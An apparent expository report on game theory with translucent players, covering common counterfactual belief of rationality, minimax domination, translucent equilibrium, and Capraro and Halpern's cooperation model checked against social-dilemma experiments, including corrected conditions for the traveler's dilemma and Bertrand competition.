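The theorem counts only domination by pure strategies, meaning those that involve no randomizing. Suppose Ann has three strategies and Bob has two, and Ann's payoffs are:

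| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 1 |

If Ann tosses a coin to choose between Top and Middle, her expected payoff is 1.5 whatever Bob does, more than the 1 she gets from Bottom, so an opaque Ann never plays Bottom. But neither Top nor Middle minimax dominates Bottom, since each can give her 0. A translucent Ann can choose Bottom if she believes that Bob would answer Top with Right and Middle with Left.

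In that case, tossing a coin would not help her, because Bob would respond to whichever strategy it picked and she would get 0. This assumes that Bob can detect the result of the toss. If he could see only that she was going to toss a coin, she could expect 1.5 and would have no reason to play Bottom. The restriction to pure strategies therefore reflects the assumption that players can detect the results of each other's coin tosses, and it makes the theory more permissive than it would be if they could hide them.

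### Salcedo's independent result

The economist Bruno Salcedo arrived at the same deletion procedure while working on a different question. In *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013), he asked which outcomes players can achieve in a single interaction, without contracts or side payments, if their choices can depend on each other. Threats of punishment help sustain such outcomes, so he needed a way to decide which threats a rational player might carry out.

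He calls an action counterfactually rationalizable if it is the player's best choice under some set of beliefs about the other players, one for each action the player could take, that allow the others only counterfactually rationalizable actions. Halpern and Pass call this concept conjectural rationalizability. He says that one action *absolutely dominates* another if its worst payoff is above the other's best payoff, the same condition as minimax domination. He proves that repeatedly removing absolutely dominated actions, in any order, leaves exactly the counterfactually rationalizable ones.

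The two results agree, which suggests that the set of surviving strategies doesn't depend on the details of states, intentions and closest-state functions. Halpern and Pass need those details to connect the procedure to common belief in rationality, a further result that Salcedo credits to them.

### Whether the theory permits too much

CCBR permits every outcome of the lawsuit game, so observing two firms play that game could never refute CCBR. Fourny calls minimax rationalizability a weak criterion because most strategies survive it in many games. Salcedo remarks that most games of interest contain no absolutely dominated actions.

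One can fairly reply that the theorem is meant to show what players' confidence in each other's rationality excludes by itself, and that a prediction needs further assumptions about their beliefs. Ordinary rationalizability is often weak too. If two people want to meet and can each go to the station or the park, both places are rationalizable for each. But ordinary rationalizability does make a sharp prediction in the prisoner's dilemma, and that prediction is lost when players are translucent. Anyone who wants to use the theory to explain cooperation has to add assumptions to get a prediction.

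Fourny replaces CCBR with much stronger assumptions. His players are rational in all possible worlds and correctly predict each other's strategies in all of them, so even a player who had chosen differently would have been rational. Repeatedly removing every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself leaves the outcomes these assumptions allow. In the lawsuit game, each firm can guarantee itself −19 by suing, so the outcomes where one firm gets −20 are removed first. Only mutual restraint and mutual lawsuits remain, so a firm can now guarantee itself 0 by holding back, and mutual lawsuits are removed too.

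This procedure never leaves more than one outcome, but it can leave none. In Ann and Bob's game, three rounds remove all nine outcomes. Fourny tried about 12 million two-player games with three strategies per player and found a solution in about 9 million. The procedure also assumes perfect prediction, which is far from the original story, where firms worry about a 10% chance of a leak.

Salcedo instead asks which counterfactual beliefs could be correct in an actual sequence of moves. Building on an example by the economist Nishihara, he describes two prisoners whose lawyer arranges their meetings with the prosecutor in random order. The lawyer tells each prisoner only whether to confess or keep silent. He advises confessing if the other prisoner has already confessed, and keeping silent otherwise.

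The same arrangement works with the payoffs of the lawsuit game. A mediator visits the firms in random order, and each must decide during the visit. A firm advised to hold back does not know whether it is deciding first or second. If it sues, there is a 50% chance that the other firm has yet to decide and will sue in response, for a payoff of −19, and a 50% chance that the other has already held back, for a payoff of 1. The expected payoff is −9, so the firm holds back.

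This arrangement avoids a problem from the previous section, where a firm that could revise its plan unseen at the last moment would always sue. Here one firm still decides last, but it can tell that it is last only if the other has already sued.

The arrangement also limits how likely a response can be for both firms. The other firm can respond only if it has not yet decided, and the two firms' chances of going first add up to 100%. With a penalty of 20 for being sued, both firms can be deterred from suing, because each needs only a 5% chance of going first. If the penalty were only 1.5, each would need a chance of about 67%, which is impossible for both at once. Under CCBR, both firms could still hold back, because each can believe that its own plan would leak with a probability of 67% or more.

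Salcedo's approach thus excludes some cooperation that CCBR permits. But it requires a mediator who can decide when the players act and watch what they do, and Salcedo acknowledges that control over the timing may be a strong assumption. The approach would be hard to apply to people whose faces reveal their intentions.

### Keeping counterfactual beliefs close to actual ones

The ε-counterfactual structures of Halpern and Pass limit translucency by capping at ε how much switching strategies can change a player's probabilities. The two theorems cover the extremes of ε = 0, where CCBR permits only rationalizable strategies, and ε = 1, where it permits every strategy that survives the deletion of minimax dominated strategies.

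In each finite game, there is also a threshold for ε below which translucency makes no difference, and CCBR gives exactly the rationalizable strategies. If the probability of every event changes by at most ε, an expected payoff changes by at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs involved. A strategy that is not a best response to any belief always falls short of some alternative by at least a fixed amount. If ε is small enough, a player's beliefs about how others would respond to a switch cannot make up that amount. The same holds in every round of deletion.

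In the lawsuit game, the threshold is 0.05, the same as for the probability of a leak. In Ann and Bob's game, the threshold is much higher if the payoffs are amounts of money. Bob gives up 1 by playing E instead of F against C, and Ann's response to a switch could cost him at most 2, so he can justify E only if ε is at least 0.5. Limiting ε to 0.1 would therefore allow cooperation in the lawsuit game but rule out Bob's choice of E.

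Nobody appears to have published a characterization for values of ε strictly between 0 and 1. Ideally, such a characterization would be a deletion procedure that takes ε as an input and reduces to the two known procedures at 0 and 1.

Such a result would only partly answer the objection, however. In the lawsuit game, CCBR rules out holding back when ε is below 0.05 and allows all four outcomes when ε is above that. The limit restricts how strongly a firm may expect its rival to respond, but it does not determine whether the firm expects any response, or whether it expects restraint in the first place.

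## Equilibrium between translucent players

Under CCBR, firm 1 may hold back while firm 2 sues, because firm 1 can be rational but mistaken about what firm 2 is doing. Nash equilibrium rules out such mistakes, since each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others actually play. To get an analogue of Nash equilibrium for translucent players, Halpern and Pass keep their rationality conditions and also assume that players know each other's strategies.

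### What the players know

There are three versions of this assumption, from weakest to strongest:

- KS: every player is certain of the strategies the others are in fact playing.
- KR: every player is also certain of how the others would in fact respond to any switch of hers.
- KW: every player is certain of the true state.

In the lawsuit model with the states HH-leak and HH-quiet, each firm is certain that both are holding back, so KS holds in both states. KR fails because neither firm knows whether news of a switch would get out. In the simpler four-state model, each firm at HH is certain that the state is HH, so KW holds there.

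The stronger assumptions permit every outcome that the weaker ones do. Halpern and Pass prove that if a strategy profile can occur in some model with KS, it can also occur in some model with KW. This is true whether they combine knowledge with CCBR or only with ordinary common belief of rationality.

### The guaranteed payoff

A player's guaranteed payoff is the most she can be sure of getting, whatever the others do. To find it, take the worst payoff of each of her strategies and pick the highest of these. A strategy profile s is individually rational if it gives every player i at least this much:

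uᵢ(s) ≥ maxₐ minₜ uᵢ(a, t)

Here a ranges over player i's strategies and t over all combinations of the others' strategies.

In the lawsuit game, a firm that holds back can end up with −20, while a firm that sues gets at least −19, so each firm can guarantee itself −19. If neither firm sues, both get 0, and if both sue, both get −19, so both profiles are individually rational. If only one firm sues, its target gets −20, so that profile is not individually rational.

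If players know each other's strategies, the profile they play must be individually rational. If firm 1 knows that firm 2 is suing, it knows that holding back will give it −20. Suing would give it at least −19 however firm 2 responded, so no belief about that response could justify holding back.

An individually rational profile always exists, because each player gets at least her guaranteed payoff if everyone chooses the strategy with the best worst case. A game may have no Nash equilibrium if players can't randomize. In matching pennies, the loser always wants to change her choice, so none of the four outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. If the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, the guaranteed payoff is −1 for both players, so all four outcomes are individually rational. A translucent loser may keep her choice because she thinks the winner would notice her switch and switch too.

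### Threats that nobody would carry out

By Theorem 4.3, players who know each other's strategies and have only ordinary common belief of rationality can play a strategy profile if and only if it is individually rational.

To prove this, Halpern and Pass take any individually rational profile and make every player certain that it is the true state. Each player also believes that if she switched, the others would do whatever was worst for her. She therefore compares her present payoff with the worst payoff of each alternative. None of these worst payoffs is above her guaranteed payoff, so she stays. Everyone is rational in this state and certain that it is the true state, so common belief of rationality follows.

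The proof does not address whether the others would want to respond this way, because ordinary common belief of rationality does not restrict what happens after a switch.

Suppose again that firm 2 can wreck both companies at a cost of 100 to each. Firm 1 can now guarantee itself only about −100, so the profile in which it holds back and firm 2 sues becomes individually rational. Firm 1 accepts −20 because it fears that firm 2 would wreck both companies if firm 1 sued back.

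CCBR rules out this fear. By Theorem 4.2, players who know each other's strategies and have CCBR can play exactly the profiles that are individually rational in the game that remains after repeatedly deleting minimax dominated strategies. The formula is the same, except that t ranges only over the others' surviving strategies. It doesn't matter whether a ranges over all of player i's strategies or only the surviving ones, because some surviving strategy has a higher worst payoff than any deleted one.

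With wrecking deleted, firm 2 has fewer ways to punish firm 1, so firm 1's guaranteed payoff goes back up to −19 and it no longer accepts −20. This excludes the profile in which firm 1 holds back and firm 2 sues, even though both strategies survive deletion.

Halpern and Pass sum up the difference between the theorems by saying that under CCBR a player can punish others only with a strategy that is rational for him, whereas with programs that read each other's code, a player can commit in advance to a punishment that would hurt him too.

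### Three numbers

The number-announcing game shows the same difference in a case where deletion also removes the players' own strategies. With k = 3, the payoffs are:

| | Bob says 1 | Bob says 2 | Bob says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann says 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |
| **Ann says 2** | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2.5 |
| **Ann says 3** | 1.5, 1 | 2.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each player can guarantee 1.5 by announcing 2 or 3, so the four profiles in which nobody announces 1 are individually rational. One of them is (2, 2). As with k = 4, each player stays at 2 only because she fears that the other would drop to 1 if she went higher.

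No rational player announces 1, so under CCBR each player can be sure of at least 2.5 from announcing 3. Announcing 2 can never yield that much, so only (3, 3) remains.

The profile (3, 3) is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. So under Theorem 4.3, translucent players can be stuck at (2, 2) when opaque players would have reached an outcome better for both. Translucency helps the two firms by making them afraid to sue, but the same kind of fear can stop players from making a change that would benefit everyone.

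### Surviving deletion is not enough

In the number-announcing game, deletion leaves one profile and the test of individual rationality has nothing left to remove. Halpern and Pass use a smaller game to show that the test is still needed:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| **b** | 150, 0 | 50, 0 |

The row player always gets 100 from a and either 150 or 50 from b, so neither strategy minimax dominates the other. The column player gets 0 in every profile. All four profiles therefore survive deletion, including (b, d), where the row player gets 50 although she could have guaranteed herself 100 by playing a.

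CCBR alone permits (b, d) because the row player may wrongly expect c. If she knows that the column player has chosen d, she switches to a. The other three profiles are individually rational. Of these, (a, d) and (b, c) are also Nash equilibria, but (a, c) is not, because an opaque row player would switch to b and get 150. A translucent row player may stay with a if she thinks the column player would respond to b with d, which he could rationally do because it would not lower his payoff.

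### Is the punishment really credible?

CCBR requires the punisher to be rational, but it doesn't require him to know what he is punishing. Fourny's game between Ann and Bob shows why this matters. After deletion, these payoffs remain:

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 6, 6 | 9, 7 |
| **C** | 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

Ann can guarantee 7 with C, and Bob can guarantee 7 with F. Theorem 4.2 therefore excludes (B, E) and permits the other three profiles.

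At (C, F), Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 9. Ann would get 9 from B if Bob stayed at F, so to stay at C she must fear that he would move to E, which would leave her with 6. But if Bob noticed her move, he would do better by staying at F, which would give him 7 instead of 6. If he didn't notice, he would have no reason to move.

The theorem still permits (C, F) because Bob could rationally play E if he believed that Ann was playing C and would answer F with B. It allows Ann to fear that switching to B would lead Bob to believe this, although he would then be wrong about her move, which he was supposed to have detected.

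A stricter definition could require the other players to know the deviator's new strategy. It would exclude (C, F) but keep mutual restraint in the lawsuit game, because a firm that knows it is being sued does best to sue back. So the theorem's account of credible punishment fits the original story about leaks well, but not every game.

### Equilibrium in a population

Capraro and Halpern define translucent equilibrium for mixed strategies, in which a player chooses each action with some probability. Such a strategy can also describe a population, so that "cooperate with probability 0.6" means 60% of the people a player might meet will cooperate.

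A mixed profile is a translucent equilibrium if there is a model with a set of states in which every player is rational, uses a strategy that has positive probability in the profile, has beliefs about the others' strategies that match the profile, and considers only states in the set possible. Rationality is therefore commonly believed in these states.

Capraro and Halpern prove that a profile is a translucent equilibrium exactly when it is *coherent* (Theorem A.6). Each strategy that a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff against the others' mixed strategies. The profile is coherent if, for every such strategy and every alternative to it, some response by the others to the alternative would leave her with no more than that payoff. If nobody randomizes, coherence is the same as individual rationality.

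This definition doesn't require CCBR, so it permits the incredible threats of Theorem 4.3. Some later work uses "translucent equilibrium" for the stricter concept in Theorem 4.2. The two concepts agree in the prisoner's dilemma if nobody randomizes, because no strategy there is minimax dominated.

Mutual cooperation is a translucent equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. It gives each player b − c, and a player who switched to defection would get 0 if the other responded by defecting. Mutual defection is also a translucent equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium of any game, because players may believe that nobody would respond to a switch. (C, D) is not a translucent equilibrium, because the cooperator gets −c and could be sure of at least 0 by defecting.

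If the players cooperate with probabilities β₁ and β₂, the profile is an equilibrium when β₁b and β₂b are both at least c, or when nobody cooperates. With b = 20 and c = 1, any two cooperation rates of at least 5% form an equilibrium. The condition is weak because a cooperator can be certain under it that the other player would detect a switch.

Capraro and Halpern get a stronger condition by fixing the detection probability α. A cooperator who switches to defection saves c but expects the other player's probability of cooperating to fall from β to (1 − α)β. Cooperation is therefore rational if αβb ≥ c. With α = 0.1, the players are in equilibrium if both cooperate at least half the time or if neither ever cooperates. A cooperation rate of 30% cannot be an equilibrium if everyone has this α.

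Capraro and Halpern put translucent equilibrium in an appendix and don't rely on it to explain experiments, because it requires strong assumptions about what players believe about each other's rationality. Their main explanation needs only a player's own beliefs about how likely others are to cooperate and to notice if the player switches strategy.

### Which equilibrium?

In the lawsuit game, mutual restraint and mutual lawsuits are both equilibria, and neither theorem gives a reason to expect one rather than the other. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but a firm that knows the other is suing has no reason not to sue.

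Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality offers one way to choose between them. In a symmetric game, where all players face the same options and payoffs, superrational players assume they will all reason alike and so make the same choice. They pick the strategy that gives the highest payoff if everyone plays it, which in the lawsuit game is holding back. Fourny (2017) proved in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that superrational profiles always survive the deletion of minimax dominated strategies and are always individually rational.

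Superrational outcomes are individually rational. If everyone plays the superrational strategy, each player gets at least as much as she would if everyone played any other strategy a, and so at least as much as the worst payoff she could get from a. Superrationality therefore selects from the outcomes that translucency already permits. But it assumes that the players reason alike, which has nothing to do with leaks, and it does not obviously apply to two players in different positions, such as Ann and Bob.

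A population's history could also affect which equilibrium it reaches. Capraro and Halpern suggest treating β as a summary of a player's past experience of cooperation. With α = 0.1 and b = 20c, only people who have met cooperators more than half the time have reason to cooperate. Two populations with the same payoffs and the same α could therefore reach different equilibria.

### Learning what would have happened

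The equilibrium concept is meant to describe beliefs that players would not revise with experience. Capraro and Halpern imagine rational players who are drawn at random from a population and update their beliefs as they play. They call the result stable if every player best responds to her beliefs and is right about how often others play each strategy. If players are opaque, only Nash equilibria are stable in this sense, but cooperation can also be stable when α is above 0.

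But this kind of stability doesn't require players to be right about what would happen if they deviated. If everyone cooperates, players never find out whether others would detect a deviation. Two firms with soundproof boardrooms could keep cooperating forever because each wrongly believes that the other would hear of its plans.

These firms satisfy KS but not KR, since each is wrong about how the other would respond. Halpern and Pass's result that KS and KW permit the same profiles doesn't change this, because it shows only that there is some possible situation in which the firms hold back and know everything, such as one in which the boardrooms do leak.

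In a mixed population, cooperators can also observe how well defectors do. Suppose that 60% of people cooperate, with b = 20, c = 1 and α = 0.1. A cooperator expects 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11, and believes that she would get 0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.8 if she switched to defection. Yet defectors get 12 on average. She can reconcile this with her belief, because the defectors intended to defect all along and so had no change of plan for others to detect. But she may not find this explanation convincing after watching defectors do better for years.

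If people instead copy whoever is doing best, cooperation declines. Once fewer than half of them cooperate, cooperating is no longer rational, even for those who still believe that α is 0.1. Universal defection is then the only remaining equilibrium.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied prisoner's dilemmas between programs that actually receive partial information about one another. They found that greater transparency led to more cooperation under replicator dynamics, a process in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

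A cooperator could also test her belief by defecting now and then. If she is right about α, others will cooperate with her 54% of the time when she defects, compared with 60% when she cooperates. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about a thousand plays of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and if she defected that often, defection would hardly be a departure from her plans.

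## Cooperation in four social dilemmas

Both cooperation and defection can be translucent equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, so the equilibrium concept cannot explain why people cooperate more in some experiments than in others. Capraro and Halpern explain these differences with a simpler model that describes a player's beliefs with two probabilities. The player intends to cooperate and expects each of the others to cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she deviated, each of the others would notice with probability α and respond by defecting.

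If a player deviates, another player still cooperates only if he was going to cooperate and doesn't notice the deviation, which has probability (1 − α)β. To find out whether the first player should cooperate, we compare her expected payoff from cooperating, when each other player cooperates with probability β, with her best expected payoff from deviating, when each cooperates with probability (1 − α)β.

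Capraro and Halpern apply the model to four social dilemmas. They define a social dilemma as a game with a single Nash equilibrium and a single profile that maximizes the players' total payoff, where every player does better under that profile than in the equilibrium. A player cooperates by playing their part in the payoff-maximizing profile and defects by playing their part in the Nash equilibrium. These are the only two choices in the prisoner's dilemma. The other three games offer many intermediate choices, but each player assumes that everyone else will either cooperate or defect. They adopted this assumption mainly to simplify the calculations, and they expect similar results without it.

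### The prisoner's dilemma

For the prisoner's dilemma, this comparison gives the same condition as in the previous section. A player cooperates if and only if

αβb ≥ c.

If β = 0.5, this requires α to be at least 0.2 when b is ten times c, and at least 0.4 when b is five times c. When b is only twice c, α has to be 1, so she must be certain that the other player would notice.

The condition describes one player, while experiments measure how many people cooperate. To connect the two, Capraro and Halpern assume that the population includes players with every combination of α and β, at least approximately. Raising b/c then adds some cooperators and loses none, so the cooperation rate goes up. Capraro and Halpern don't predict how far it goes up, which depends on how common each combination is. If α and β were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, 15% of these players would cooperate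 at b/c = 2 and 67% at b/c = 10.

*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) tested this direction with 348 people. Each played once, for real money, against an anonymous partner in the same room. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator got $1, and two defectors got $2 each. Only the payoff from mutual cooperation, x, varied between sessions. After choosing, participants guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points.

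These payoffs fit the b and c version only when x = 6, where b = 5 and c = 1, but the same comparison works for the other games. A cooperator expects βx + (1 − β), and a defector expects 2 + 5(1 − α)β, so cooperation is rational if β(x − 6 + 5α) ≥ 1. The last column of the table gives the smallest α that satisfies this condition for someone with the average cooperator's guess.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperation rate | Cooperators' average guess | α needed |
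|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | more than 1 |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 0.74 |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 0.51 |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 0.30 |

Cooperation rose with x, as the model predicts, but the last column conflicts with it. When x = 3, even a player who is certain of detection should cooperate only if she expects at least half of the others to cooperate. On average, the cooperators guessed that fewer than half would, so at least some of them were not acting as the model describes. Having just cooperated may also have inflated their guesses. If so, their β was lower when they chose, and the required values of α are even higher.

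In the experiment, β also changed with the payoffs. Charness and colleagues asked another 199 people, who did not play, to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess rose from 46% at x = 3 to 63% at x = 6. Among the players, each extra dollar for mutual cooperation raised the cooperation rate by about 12 percentage points. But when Charness and colleagues compared players with the same guess, the effect was only about 3 points, and the evidence for it was weak. So most of the increase accompanied a change in β, whereas Capraro and Halpern's argument holds β fixed.

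Players' guesses were closely related to what they did. Only one of the 24 players who expected a cooperation rate below 10% cooperated, compared with all 12 who expected at least 90%. This would happen if people with a higher β are more willing to cooperate, but also if people assume that others act as they do.

Charness and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska that varied the payoff from mutual defection. Each participant made eleven choices, one of which counted for payment, and cooperation was more common when mutual defection paid less. The model also predicts this, because a player expects mutual defection if someone notices her deviation.

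Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) varied the ratio b/c directly in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*. They recruited 308 people online, gave them ten cents each, and let them transfer any amount to a partner, who received 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 times as much. At higher ratios, more people gave everything and fewer gave nothing. Capraro and Halpern report that cooperation was close to 80% at a ratio of 10.

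However, 19% of participants gave exactly half, and this share did not change significantly with the ratio. In the model, giving half is never the best choice, because a player who keeps five cents is as likely to be detected as one who keeps all ten. If she deviates at all, she should give nothing. Explaining why these participants gave half would require letting α depend on the size of the deviation or adding another motive, such as the wish to be fair that many of them mentioned.

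### The public goods game

In the public goods game, each of N players has one dollar and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. Each dollar in the pool pays every player ρ dollars, where ρ, the marginal return, is between 1/N and 1. Each dollar contributed therefore returns less than a dollar to the contributor but more than a dollar to the group.

A player who contributes her dollar expects β(N − 1) of the others to contribute too, which gives her ρ(1 + β(N − 1)). If she keeps her dollar, she expects 1 + ρ(1 − α)β(N − 1). Keeping only part of it is worse than keeping it all, since the risk of detection is the same. She therefore cooperates if and only if

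αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The right side is her gain from keeping the dollar. The left side is her expected loss, because on average αβ(N − 1) players would notice and withhold their contributions, each worth ρ to her.

With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, α must be at least 0.67 in a group of 4 but only 0.11 in a group of 20. A player who defects in the larger group risks losing more contributions, because more people might notice. Raising the marginal return ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 also lowers the required α in the group of 4, from 0.67 to 0.22. Capraro and Halpern cite several experiments, beginning with one by Isaac, Walker and Thomas in 1984, in which people contributed more when the marginal return was higher.

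For group size, they rely partly on an experiment that Capraro ran with the mathematician Hélène Barcelo, reported in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015). Participants recruited online played once, with ten cents each and a marginal return of 0.5. The 66 people in groups of 40 contributed more than the 62 people in groups of 4, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.0002).

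Other studies give a less clear picture. Barcelo and Capraro cite Jennifer Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments, which found a moderate positive effect of group size that was significant only at the 10% level. Those experiments used repeated games, where people can also respond to what others did earlier. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (2019) lists studies with positive, negative and null effects. If α and β were spread evenly as before, the model would imply a large effect, with cooperation rising from 30% in groups of 4 to 79% in groups of 20.

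Part of the disagreement may come from what experimenters hold constant. If they fix ρ, each contribution is worth more to the group as the group grows. If they instead fix the total return on a dollar, ρN, each player's share shrinks as the group grows. The table shows how large αβ must be in each case, starting from the same 4-player game.

| Group size | Marginal return fixed at 0.5 | Total return fixed at 2 |
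|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

With a fixed total return, the model therefore predicts less cooperation in larger groups. Nearly all of the change comes between 4 and 20 players, because the required value of αβ cannot exceed 0.5. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compared groups of 4, 20 and 40 in one-shot games under both arrangements. With the total return fixed, cooperation was lower in groups of 20 but not in groups of 40. Only the result for groups of 20 agrees with the model, which predicts almost the same level of cooperation in the two larger groups.

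Barcelo and Capraro also tested a prisoner's dilemma for N players, in which a cooperator pays c = 10 cents to create a benefit of b = 30 cents that the other players share equally. A player who expects a fraction β of the others to cooperate expects to receive βb if she cooperates and (1 − α)βb if she defects. The condition for cooperating is therefore αβb ≥ c for every N, so group size should make no difference. But the 78 people in groups of 11 cooperated less than the 75 people in pairs.

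The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than in the public goods game (P = 0.0404). If the difference is real, the model can account for it only by assuming that people expect less cooperation (a lower β) from members of larger groups. That is possible, but the model doesn't explain where β comes from, so it gives no reason for β to fall with group size here and not in the public goods game.

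In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) used a game in which the pool's total benefit is limited, with early contributions very valuable and later ones adding less. Groups of intermediate size cooperated most. Translucency could help explain this, because a deviator in a small group has few observers, while one in a large group may lose little if some of the others stop contributing. But Capraro and Halpern's condition does not cover this game, because it assumes that every contribution is worth the same.

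### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, an airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole-dollar amount between L and H. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, it pays the lower amount plus a bonus t to the traveler who claimed less, and the lower amount minus a penalty t to the other. Capraro and Halpern write b for the bonus, but this report uses t to avoid confusion with the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma.

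If t is at least 2, each traveler wants to claim one dollar less than the other. For example, if both cooperate, which means claiming H, one of them could instead claim H − 1 and get H − 1 + t rather than H. The same reasoning applies at every lower claim, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim L.

A cooperator gets H if the other traveler also claims H, and L − t if he claims L. She expects

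βH + (1 − β)(L − t).

She might deviate by claiming either H − 1 or L. Claims in between are worse than H − 1, because she expects the other traveler to claim either H or L. Writing γ for (1 − α)β, she expects γ(H − 1 + t) + (1 − γ)(L − t) from claiming H − 1, and L + γt from claiming L. For cooperation to be rational, it has to do at least as well as both, which gives two limits on the bonus:

- Claiming L does not pay if t ≤ β(H − L)/(1 − αβ).
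- Claiming H − 1 does not pay if α ≥ 1/2, or if t ≤ (1 + α(H − L − 1))/(1 − 2α).

The second limit differs from the published one. In the 2014 preprint, Capraro and Halpern start from the correct payoffs but give the limit as (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2α). The 2016 conference version contains the same expression.

The mistake is easiest to see with an opaque player, for whom α = 0. The correct limit is then t ≤ 1, so she never cooperates if the bonus is 2 or more. Under the printed limit, t ≤ H − L − 1, she would often cooperate at larger bonuses. Suppose L = 100, H = 200, t = 50 and β = 0.5. An opaque player expects 125 from claiming 200 and 149.50 from claiming 199, so she should claim 199, but under the printed limit of 99 she would cooperate.

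With the same L, H and β, the values of α that cooperation requires are as follows:

| Bonus | Corrected condition | Printed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two versions agree at a bonus of 80 because the stronger temptation there is to claim L, and Capraro and Halpern's limit for that deviation is correct. At the smaller bonuses, the stronger temptation is to undercut by a dollar, and the printed condition wrongly implies that even an opaque player would resist it.

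The correction does not change the predicted effect of the bonus, because both limits make cooperation harder to justify as t rises. Capraro and Halpern cite a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues in which cooperation fell as the bonus rose. The corrected condition also fits the theory better, because it makes cooperation depend on some belief in translucency.

In the traveler's dilemma, the explanation relies more on the assumption that α, the chance of being detected, is the same for every deviation. A traveler who claims 199 instead of 200 has hardly changed her plans, and she might reasonably think this is harder to notice than a switch to 100. Yet with a bonus of 50, she has reason to stay at 200 only if she thinks the other traveler has at least a 25% chance of detecting a change of one dollar.

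### Bertrand competition

Undercutting also matters in Bertrand competition, where N firms sell the same product and each chooses a whole-number price from L to H, with L at least 2. The firm with the lowest price makes the sale and earns that price, and the others earn nothing. Firms that tie for the lowest price share the sale equally. A firm cooperates by charging H, but the only Nash equilibrium is for every firm to charge L.

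A cooperating firm earns H/N if all the others also charge H, and otherwise nothing, so it expects βᴺ⁻¹H/N. Again there are two deviations to consider. If the firm charges H − 1, it makes the sale when all the others still charge H, and it expects γᴺ⁻¹(H − 1), where γ is again (1 − α)β. If it charges L, it shares the sale with any other firms that charge L. Capraro and Halpern write its expected payoff as a sum over the possible numbers of such firms, which simplifies to L(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹)/N. Cooperation is therefore rational if and only if both of these conditions hold:

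- (1 − α)ᴺ⁻¹(H − 1) ≤ H/N, so that undercutting by one does not pay.
- βᴺ⁻¹H ≥ L(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹), so that charging the floor does not pay.

In the preprint, Capraro and Halpern leave out the undercutting condition because, they say, a cooperating firm "clearly" expects at least as much as one that undercuts. This isn't true in general. With two firms and H = 100, if the other firm charges 100, a cooperator shares the sale and gets 50, while a firm that undercuts gets 99. A firm will cooperate rather than undercut only if α is at least 0.495. The 2016 version corrects the error by adding the condition.

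With H = 100 again, a firm with α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and one competitor cooperates as long as the price floor is no higher than 40. With three competitors, the floor can be no higher than 9. These results agree with the experiments that Capraro and Halpern cite, in which Martin Dufwenberg, Uri Gneezy and their colleagues found less cooperation with more firms and with a higher price floor.

The prediction about the price floor holds in general. Raising the floor L does not change the undercutting condition and makes the other condition harder to meet, so a higher floor never causes a firm to start cooperating.

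The prediction about the number of firms doesn't hold in general, because adding firms makes undercutting easier to deter. With H = 100, the required α falls from 0.495 with two firms to 0.37 with four and 0.22 with ten. A firm that undercuts three competitors must go unnoticed by all three, and the risk of being noticed grows faster with the number of firms than the gain from not sharing the sale.

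With a price floor of 2, a firm with α = 0.4 and β = 0.9 that has one competitor expects 45 from cooperating and about 53 from undercutting, so it undercuts. With three competitors, it expects about 18 from cooperating and about 16 from undercutting, so it cooperates. It continues to cooperate in markets of up to 30 firms. In larger markets it stops cooperating, because the others are too unlikely to all charge 100.

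When competitors enter, some firms stop cooperating and others start. Capraro and Halpern's assumption that every combination of α and β occurs in the population is therefore not enough to predict the effect of adding firms. If most firms were like the one in the example, cooperation would be more common with four firms than with two. The assumption is enough in the other three games because each change in the payoffs moves all players in the same direction.

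The correction also makes the predicted effect smaller. If α and β are spread evenly and the floor is 2, the preprint's condition implies that 98% of firms cooperate in a market of two and 71% in a market of four. With the undercutting condition included, the figures are 49% and 45%.

Changing how firms detect a deviation can restore the original prediction. Capraro and Halpern assume that each competitor notices independently of the others. If instead either all of them hear about a price cut or none do, as might happen if the news spreads through a trade association, undercutting escapes notice with probability 1 − α however many firms there are. The required α then rises from 0.495 with two firms to 0.75 with four, and adding firms never makes cooperation easier to justify. The change would make no difference in the public goods game, where a player's expected payoff depends only on the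 average number of people who notice.

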